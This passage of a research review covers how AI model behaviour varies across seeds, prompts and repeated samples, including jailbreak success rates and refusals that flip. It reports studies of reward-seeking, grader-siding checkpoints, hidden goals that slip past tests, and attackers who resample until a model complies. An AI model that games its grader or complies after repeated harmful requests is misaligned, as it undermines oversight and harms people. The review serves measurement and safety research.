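The data clearly matter more for the average than for the pattern. But the intervals for the average are wide, so the data may matter less than the pretraining run even for the average.

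The two columns can differ because shifting every prompt's rate by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged, while increases and decreases that cancel out leave the average unchanged. Suppose three jailbreaks succeed against one model 20%, 40% and 60% of the time. A second model with rates of 30%, 50% and 70% has a higher average, but its correlation with the first is 1. A third with rates of 60%, 40% and 20% has the same average as the first, but their correlation is −1. Changing the data recipe is more like the second case, because it makes a model more or less willing to answer in general. A new pretraining run is more like the third, raising some rates and lowering others, and most of those changes cancel over thousands of prompts.

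Changing the random seed in post-training can also slightly change how often a model refuses overall, while hardly affecting which prompts are the most dangerous. To check their procedure, Chang and colleagues applied it to OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They varied the seed only for the last stage of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With three different seeds, the models refused 52.9%, 46.6% and 48.1% of one set of jailbreaks. Yet across harmful prompts, the corrected correlation between models trained with different seeds was at least 0.981.

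A measured average transfers to a new run better than a list of successful jailbreaks does. One model's average typically differs from the long-run average for its recipe by 3.44 percentage points, so two pretraining runs of the same recipe should differ by about 4.9 points (√2 × 3.44). That is a modest error relative to the overall average of 53%, as scored by the judge.

That error is still too large for comparing datasets. The averages of the 25 recipes have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so choosing one model from each of two recipes gave the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. If σ is the standard deviation of models around their recipe's average, τ is the standard deviation between recipes, and both follow bell curves, the probability of a reversal is

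arctan(σ/τ)/π,

which is 25% for these values. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduces σ to 1.99 points and the probability of a reversal to about 16%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because chance also inflates the estimate of τ.

### Repeating a run with its own seed

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed and bit-for-bit identical starting weights. After post-training, the average corrected correlation was 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run, 0.844 between models from the three same-seed runs, and 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds. Reusing the seed therefore recovered only about 18% of the agreement lost by repeating pretraining with a different seed. In two further runs, the team detected no recovery from reusing only the starting weights or only the data order.

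Runs with the same seed drifted apart quickly because processors don't repeat the arithmetic exactly. In a short test, their weights differed by a few parts per million after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of a full rerun, the weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. The drift wasn't visible in the rerun's loss, which stayed about as close to the average as the loss in the other runs.

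Post-training was much more repeatable. When the team repeated it for twelve combinations of model and seed, with the work divided differently between processors, the corrected correlation averaged 0.9999. Refusal rates on each set of prompts shifted by at most 2.3 percentage points.

Knowing the pretraining seed therefore does little to help a forecaster predict which jailbreaks will work. Even this small benefit is uncertain, because the experiment compares only a few pretraining runs. On harmless prompts, runs with the same seed agreed slightly less (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851).

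### Errors by the judge and the limits of small models

The judge counted many refusals as successful jailbreaks. Two members of the team labeled 400 answers by hand, without seeing the judge's labels. Only about 53% of the answers the judge counted as successes were actual successes, although it missed few of those. Correcting for this nearly halves the average success rate, from 52.8% to 27.8% (95% interval 23.0% to 32.4%).

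Two models that share a pretraining run give similar answers, so the judge may make the same mistakes on both and inflate their correlation. An error of the same size for every model would not affect comparisons between them. Chang and colleagues checked for shared mistakes by hand-labeling 1,200 answers from four models. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) when measured with human labels and by 0.203 when measured with the judge. The effect is therefore present in the human labels too, though the judge may overestimate its size.

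For one recipe, the effect of sharing a pretraining run was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion, the largest size tested. The drop at the largest size fits the theory that wider networks vary less, but three runs at each of three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Some of the smaller runs also continued past their planned length, which may have changed the learning rate at the checkpoint the team used. PolyPythias has more seeds per size, but its models never learned to refuse.

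Testing larger models would take much more processor time. Repeating one run of a one-billion-parameter model took about 745 hours on recent Nvidia chips, and each of the seven-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues took about 15,000 hours on older ones. The results also cover only one style of post-training. Replacing the safety examples with other public ones hardly changed the effect, but Chang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers it produces and is now a major part of training.

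### Chance in post-training

In earlier work that Chang and colleagues cite, Fraser and colleagues (2025) held the pretrained model fixed and found that the seed of a fine-tuning run on harmless data affects how harmful the model's answers are. Lu and colleagues (2026) took branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their training text, and found that their refusal behavior differed after identical post-training.

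Instruction following can vary just as much between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs that taught a model to reason in Greek, in which 3%, 10% and 41% of answers lacked the requested final line. Test noise on 1,000 questions is only one or two percentage points, so it doesn't explain these differences. Changing the seed also affected how well one model recognized true logical statements. It correctly recognized 84.7% of them with one seed but only 17.3% with another, when it called many of the rest "unknown".

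Variation this large makes it hard to tell whether a change to the training helped. The benchmark scores of the three runs had a standard deviation σ of 4.4 points. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the training needs about

n = 2(3.24σ/Δ)²

runs. That is 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2, more than the team could afford.

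A later stage of reinforcement learning reduced the share of answers without the requested line from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards had no effect. If every run ended near 2.5%, the spread between runs would also be small, but confirming this would take repeated runs. Those are easier to arrange for a final line that a program can check than for a refusal that needs judgment.

The spread also depends on the method of post-training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on survey questions where most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. The share of training examples with the Democratic answer ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Their agreement score is

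D/(D + R),

where D and R are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the Democratic and the Republican majority answer. Training generally exaggerated the imbalance in the data. With 60% Democratic examples, for instance, one model had an agreement score of 72%.

The team repeated the training with three seeds, and the exaggeration appeared each time. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, with the same training plus DPO or GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers. The table gives the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds, in percentage points.

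| Training sequence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning reduced the spread on all three models. Adding GRPO instead roughly doubled it on Qwen and nearly tripled it on OLMo, but reduced it on Llama. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO adds variation because the model learns from answers it samples during training, so different seeds lead to different rewards.

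The spread on one model is hard to predict from the spread on another. GRPO followed by DPO gave the smallest spread on Qwen and the largest on both of the others. Each figure pools eleven data mixtures, which improves precision, but by less than 33 separate runs would suggest, because for each seed the later stages for all eleven mixtures started from the same earlier model. Still, the average effect had the same direction everywhere, while the effect of a training sequence on the spread depended on the model.

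### Which traits reinforcement learning favors

Seed experiments measure the spread after training, but a forecast would be more useful if it explained why a behavior becomes more or less common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that change how often a trait appears, where a trait is any feature of a model's behavior that can be present or absent.

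A trait can spread even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor w, whose average is 1. If T is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the others, the trait's new rate is E(wT) and its old rate is E(T). Because E(w) = 1, the change is

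E(wT) − E(w)E(T) = Cov(w, T).

A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers that training reinforces. The paper tests the equation on an artificial model with a limited set of possible answers, where every term can be calculated exactly. Although the reward depended only on answer quality, traits correlated with quality became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer. The equation's predictions closely matched both changes.

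The same arithmetic shows how reinforcement learning could widen the spread between runs. Suppose answers with a trait earn a reward 60% of the time and other answers 50%, and each round of training multiplies an answer's probability in proportion to its reward rate. The odds of the trait then grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. The table shows two runs that start with different rates of the trait.

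| Rounds of training | Run starting at 10% | Run starting at 1% | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 10 | 41% | 6% | 35 |
| 20 | 81% | 28% | 53 |
| 40 | 99% | 94% | 6 |

The difference between the two runs grows almost sixfold, then nearly disappears as both approach 100%. A forecaster who knew only the average trait rate at the start would miss this, and one who extrapolated the early growth in spread would greatly overestimate the later spread. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, also describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

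Much of the interest in these models concerns reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines this as actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on that. It differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it. Its behavior looks correct, so ordinary tests may not reveal the reward-seeking.

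*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, led to the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough. The boundary between where reward-seeking becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when starting probability and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, so a developer could in principle extrapolate it.

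Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run sided more with their grader. They had first trained each checkpoint on artificial documents describing what the grader wanted and what another authority, such as the users, wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. The disagreement could be due to differences in the models' data, size or training, or to chance. Ruling out chance would require repeating the reinforcement learning on each model with several seeds.

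## Variation within one model: prompts, repeated answers and task length

After a company releases a model, its training seed and checkpoint are fixed, but its behavior still varies. Repeating or rewording a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one, or a refusal into a harmful answer.

### Ten successes in a row

Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of its attempts, averaged over many tasks, and a user needs it to do one of those tasks ten times without a mistake. If the success rate is 90% on every task and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten successes is 0.9^10, or 35%. But most models have high success rates on some tasks and rates near zero on others, so the chance also depends on how much the rates differ.

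The beta-binomial model is a common way to describe this. Each task has its own success probability p, which comes from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and attempts at the same task are independent. The average success rate is α/(α + β). When both parameters are below 1, most tasks have a p near 0 or 1. The probability of n successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is

E(pⁿ) = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1).

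Each factor is the chance of one more success after all the earlier ones. The factors rise toward 1 because every success is evidence that the task is easy. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average success rate is still 90%, but streaks are much more common.

| Successes in a row | All tasks alike | Success rates follow Beta(0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 79% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% |
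| 100 | 0.003% | 59% |

Failures also cluster. If all tasks are equally hard, a second attempt after a failure still succeeds 90% of the time. If success rates across tasks follow a Beta(0.9, 0.1) distribution, it succeeds only 45% of the time, because the first failure is evidence that the task is hard.

The correlation between two attempts at the same task, ρ = 1/(α + β + 1), measures the clustering. If μ is the average success rate, the number of successes in n attempts at one task has variance

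nμ(1 − μ)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Any variance above the value at ρ = 0 is overdispersion. In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the standard deviation of the number of successes in ten attempts is 2.2 instead of 0.95. A forecaster who knows μ and ρ can predict how often a model will succeed repeatedly, as long as the beta distribution has roughly the right shape.

### Overdispersion on real benchmarks

The excess variation is large in practice. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, studied repeated runs on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and Toolathlon, a set of long tasks that agents carry out with software tools. They started from a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Adding a beta-binomial term for extra variation markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks. Difficulty alone therefore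 can't explain the clustering, and some agents may, for example, have particular strengths or blind spots. The ranking of the agents barely changed, but the usual methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty in their scores.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the clustering for individual models. They gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems. The median ρ was 0.74, which would make α + β only about 0.34 in a beta-binomial model.

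With clustering this strong, repeating a test adds little precision. If a model makes R attempts at each of N problems, the variance of its score is

μ(1 − μ)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/R)/N.

More attempts shrink only the second term, so they reduce the variance by a factor of 1/ρ at most. Even unlimited attempts would narrow the median model's error bar by only 14%. Treating all 495 attempts as independent gives an error bar about half as wide as it should be for predicting the score on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for predicting the score on a rerun of the same problems. With correct error bars, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighboring models on the leaderboard were too small to show which model was better.

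Zhou and colleagues also tested whether they could forecast spread. They estimated ρ from two or three attempts at half of the problems and used it to predict ρ on the other half. The average error was about 0.1, compared with 0.08 when they used all five attempts, so a pilot study with fewer attempts is nearly as good as a full one. Predicting ρ for a different model is harder, since ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models. They set the temperature to 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably make attempts less alike.

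Overdispersion also affects AI judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes 42 settings in which a judge graded the same answers repeatedly. Intervals that assumed independent trials never contained the true rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers. Beta-binomial intervals contained it in 19 of 21 settings on one benchmark but only 12 of 21 on a harder one.

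Taking a majority vote among several judgments helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) shows that the judgments on a question tended to be nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. Adding votes left the majority's error rate about the same, whereas independent errors would have cancelled out.

### Rewording the prompt

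Benchmark scores usually come from a single prompt format, though many others would have served equally well. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) proposed sampling prompts at random from a large set of variations that preserve the meaning, such as a reworded instruction, different labels for the answer options or extra spaces. They then report the mean and variance of the scores.

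Their rule for how many formats to test has two settings, a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. A sample of n formats is large enough if the estimated mean and variance each fall within ε of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They chose ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, and used 100 formats as a stand-in for the full set. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ across formats, the mean needs about

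n = (1.64σ/ε)²

formats. That is 24 formats when σ is 3 percentage points and only 3 when it is 1 point.

The same tolerance is far too loose for forecasting the variance. A standard deviation of 3 points is a variance of 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an estimate could be ten times the true variance and still fall within 0.01 of it.

Lior and colleagues tested five models that were near the frontier in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The models' score ranges often overlapped so much that a developer could have made a favored model come first by choosing the format. The number of formats needed varied between models and benchmarks, but the number needed for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was also enough for a 70-billion-parameter one. This is a useful forecast from a small model to a larger one, although it gives only an upper limit and comes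 from one pair of related models.

Some apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) describes tests of seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. Automatic scoring often rejected correct answers that used a synonym or unexpected phrasing. When another AI model graded the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates, and the models' ranking became more stable.

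### Prompt sensitivity in stronger models

Larger models depend less on wording in some families but not in others. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent comparison, altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: typos and spacing errors, stray characters around the prompt, added context such as a persona, and rewording. Human experts and an AI judge found that 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them.

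The table gives the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy within one kind of alteration, averaged over the benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Average of all four kinds | Rewording only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6.7 | 0.6 |
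| Qwen3, 32 billion | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

The gap shrank as model size increased in the Llama family, but in the Qwen family it rose and then fell. GPT-5 was more sensitive than the largest Qwen model, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Rewording had little effect on most models, while typos lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 9 points. A single alteration still changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

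Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in correctness came from changing the prompt rather than from differences in question difficulty. The share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because the team ran each version of a question only once, and some answers would have changed on a second run of the same prompt.

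Reasoning step by step helped only a little. Typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 2.8 points without it and 2.4 points with it. Both commercial models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the results may not hold for current models.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) covers models that answer questions about images. Across prompt formats, accuracy varied by 7.1 points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and by 2.6 for one with 32 billion. In the Gemma family, accuracy varied more for the larger model, by 5.9 points compared with 3.9 for the smaller one. Accuracy also varied substantially for GPT-5.2 models.

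The gaps are smaller than some older ones. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which Llama-2-70B-chat's scores on its best and worst prompts differed by 45 points.

Measurements inside the models show a clearer trend. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, divided the log-odds of the right answer into contributions from groups of words. For instance, "green" and "hand" contribute jointly because together they can mean "beginner". The team then measured how much these contributions changed after small edits to the prompt template, such as capitalizing a word. Across 50 open models, the contributions changed less in larger models, in instruction-trained models and when prompts included worked examples.

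However, these changes don't reliably predict whether the answer will change. In the examples that Qin and colleagues examined, 60% to 80% of the important contributions shifted substantially even when the answer stayed the same. Their results suggest that scale makes a model's internal calculations steadier, but a forecaster couldn't use these results to calculate how much a benchmark score will vary.

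### Refusals that flip

For harmful requests, inconsistent answers matter more than a few points of accuracy. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

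Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Most of the variation came with higher temperatures, as the table shows. Each figure is the percentage of requests that did not get the same label with all five seeds.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
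| 0.7 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 17.2 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

The models fully complied least often at temperature 1.0, in 3.0% of answers, even though their refusals were least consistent there. Larsen suggests that their text may have become too incoherent to be helpful. A tester who looked only at the average compliance rate would have concluded that raising the temperature made the models safer.

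The flip rates are less alarming because many flips were between refusal and partial help, and because copyright requests were far less stable than other requests. When Larsen merged partial help with refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. On Llama, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed for 89% of copyright requests, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests.

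The judge also added some variation. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 sometimes produced identical text five times, and the judge still gave it different labels. This explains at least 9 of the 81 flips for that model at that temperature.

A flip rate also depends on the number of answers, so figures from different studies aren't directly comparable. If a model complies with a request with probability p, the chance that n answers include both a refusal and a compliant answer is

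1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of flipping, the chance of seeing at least one flip is 5% in five answers, 18% in 20 and 63% in 100. A request whose answer never flips in a short test can still produce many flips across a million users.

Larsen recommends sampling at least three answers per request. For Llama, one answer matched the majority label from 20 answers in 92.5% of cases, and the majority of three answers matched it in 95.1%. But the majority label is the wrong measure for a rare danger. If a model complies with a bomb-making request one time in ten, the majority label is "refusal", and a tester who sees one refusal is counted as correct, even though an attacker can repeat the request until the model complies. Among the 454 model-request pairs in which Larsen saw any full compliance, an attacker would typically need about two attempts to get it.

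These were plain requests without jailbreak text. Rewording a request can shift the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, so the danger from one phrasing may be a poor guide to the danger from another.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is dangerous in a different way from one that errs at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of error will dominate as models improve. They split a model's expected error on each question into two parts,

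error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance/Σ error,

where both sums run over all the questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time. Unlike the seed experiments, this measure keeps the model fixed and varies only the sampling and, on some benchmarks, the worked examples in the prompt.

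The arithmetic is simplest for software tasks, where each test of the model's code passes or fails. If a test passes with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is therefore

Σ p(1 − p)/Σ (1 − p),

which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would turn into a success on a second attempt. In the example with ten successes in a row, it is 90% if all tasks are alike and 45% under Beta(0.9, 0.1).

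For multiple-choice questions, the team used the probabilities f that the model gave to the answer options in each sample. If y puts all the probability on the right option and f̄ is the model's average, calculated from logarithms of the probabilities and rescaled to add up to 1, the expected loss is

KL(y, f̄) + E(KL(f̄, f)),

using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the seed comparisons. The first term plays the role of bias² and the second is the variance. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

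Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question in most experiments and found that this gave stable estimates. If the true success rate is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 30 samples and 22 with five.

RobertM, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected to the measure's name in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* because "incoherence" suggests muddled thinking or the lack of a stable goal. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" by this definition, yet it would hardly ever make a mistake. The pass-or-fail formula has the same property, since a model that passes each test 99.9% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.999.

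One author agreed that the word had caused confusion, and the team revised the paper to use "error-incoherence". Another author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, defended the idea behind it. He replied that RobertM's hypothetical model would be safer than one with mostly consistent errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies. That is plausible, but the measure describes only the makeup of the errors, and a safety forecast also has to predict how many there will be.

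### Longer reasoning

The clearest result in *The Hot Mess of AI* is that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, in every setting tested. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software problems and questions about safety. They sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned on average, or by how many actions it took.

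Models reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the team divided each model's answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

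*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A short chain of reasoning may be able to support only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can support almost any of them. The extra scatter would then come from the questions rather than from a fault in the model. This matters little for forecasting the scatter, but it does matter to anyone who hopes to reduce it by making models reason less.

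*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence combines problems with different remedies. An agent may lose track of an early instruction during a long task, fail to look up something it needed to know, or weigh its values badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would fix the first failure but not the other two. The post predicts that forgotten instructions cause most of the rise in error-incoherence with task length, but reports no experiment to test this.

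Reasoning length may also be a good basis for forecasts across model sizes. On the science questions, the relation between reasoning length and error-incoherence was nearly identical for all the Qwen3 models, even though the larger ones were more accurate. The team found that length was a better indicator of error-incoherence than model size. A developer could measure the relation on a small model and apply it to a larger one, although the team did not test such a forecast on a new model family.

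Averaging several answers reduces the scatter. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. An agent can't average actions such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

### Larger models and the synthetic optimizer

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. The team divided the MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models grew to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed flat or rose noisily on the hardest.

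Whether spread is harder to forecast than an average depends partly on how bias and variance change with size. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group of questions as size increased, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. A forecaster could therefore estimate the trend in bias from questions of any difficulty, but would need to estimate the trend in variance separately for each group.

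RobertM objected that the abstract emphasizes the few cases where larger models were more incoherent. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that size does not reliably make errors more consistent. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between size and incoherence "inconsistent" and the effect of length "our most robust finding". This evidence gives little support to a forecast that error-incoherence will rise with model size or to a forecast that it will disappear.

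The strongest evidence that larger models can become more incoherent comes from an artificial task. The team trained transformers of several sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Each training example gave the model a position, and the model had to predict the optimizer's next step. In the test, the model started from a new position and followed its own predictions, so errors could build up.

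Larger models imitated the steps better and ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. In a hypothetical example, bias² and variance both start at 1, bias² falls in inverse proportion to model size, and variance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of size.

| Relative model size | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
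| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 99% |

The errors become almost purely random while the total error falls by a factor of about 200. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They see this as a reason to expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

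RobertM argued that the experiment gives almost no evidence about this, because the small models missed the target for lack of ability, not because they were aiming at a different one. On this view, their bias is not misalignment in the usual sense. Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends measured in toy systems have often carried over to much larger models and are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

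The toy task can show that bias and variance may shrink at different rates, but not how an AI with a wrong goal would behave, because every training example pointed to the right goal. The benchmarks have a similar limit, which the authors acknowledge. Measuring bias requires a known correct answer, and a model with a hidden goal might answer all the test questions correctly.

### Whether agents have become more consistent

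Accuracy has improved faster than consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. If p̂ is the share of successful attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is

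(2p̂ − 1)²,

averaged over all the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half of the time scores 0.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and newer models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Over the 24 months, the team's overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well agents predict their own failures, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models judge their own chances of success more accurately than earlier ones and violate fewer rules. Models still differ a lot in how much rewording a task affects them, though the latest ones are modestly better.

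Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, which makes their attempts differ.

Arithmetic may explain part of this. In terms of the average success rate μ and the correlation ρ between attempts, expected consistency with many attempts is

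1 − 4μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ).

If ρ stays at 0.5, consistency is 0.82 at an average success rate of 10%, 0.50 at 50%, and 0.82 again at 90%. A model that nearly always fails therefore scores as highly as one that nearly always succeeds, and a model that improves from 10% to 50% gets a lower consistency score. Above 50%, consistency rises with accuracy if ρ stays fixed. If accuracy rises in that range while consistency stays flat, ρ must be falling, which means that more of the tasks have uncertain outcomes than the gain in accuracy would suggest.

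Using only five attempts also raises the scores. A task with a true success rate of 50% has an average measured consistency of 0.2 rather than 0. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. They also used a single agent program for each benchmark, and another might give different results.

On GAIA, a forecaster who assumed that each new model would do about as well as the last would have been nearly right about reliability but would have missed the gains in accuracy. On τ-bench, the same forecaster would have underestimated both.

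## Measuring failure rates too small to count

Testers usually estimate a failure rate by sampling answers and counting the failures, which works well when failures are common. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of getting through a test of 1,000 answers without a failure. To measure rates this low, researchers can sample from an altered process in which failures are common, then correct for the alteration. This can greatly reduce the computation needed, but it can also underestimate the rate without any sign that it has done so. It also doesn't correct errors made by the judge that labels the answers.

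### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05, or about 3. After a test without failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that

p < 3/n.

A test of 1,000 answers with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million answers. Counting gives almost no information about rates below that. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the count is nearly always zero whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

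The bound also assumes independent trials, but repeated answers to the same query are correlated. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.74 on programming problems. At that correlation, ten answers to each of 100 queries would give about as much information as 130 independent answers.

Measuring a failure rate takes more data than bounding it. If each answer fails with probability p, the number of failures in n answers averages np and has a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about a million answers at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

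| Failure rate | Failure-free answers needed to rule out a higher rate | Answers needed to measure the rate to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by sampling from a distribution where the event is common and reweighting the results. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x to a fixed query, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The query's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a sampled answer is harmful, is

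μ = Σ p(x)h(x),

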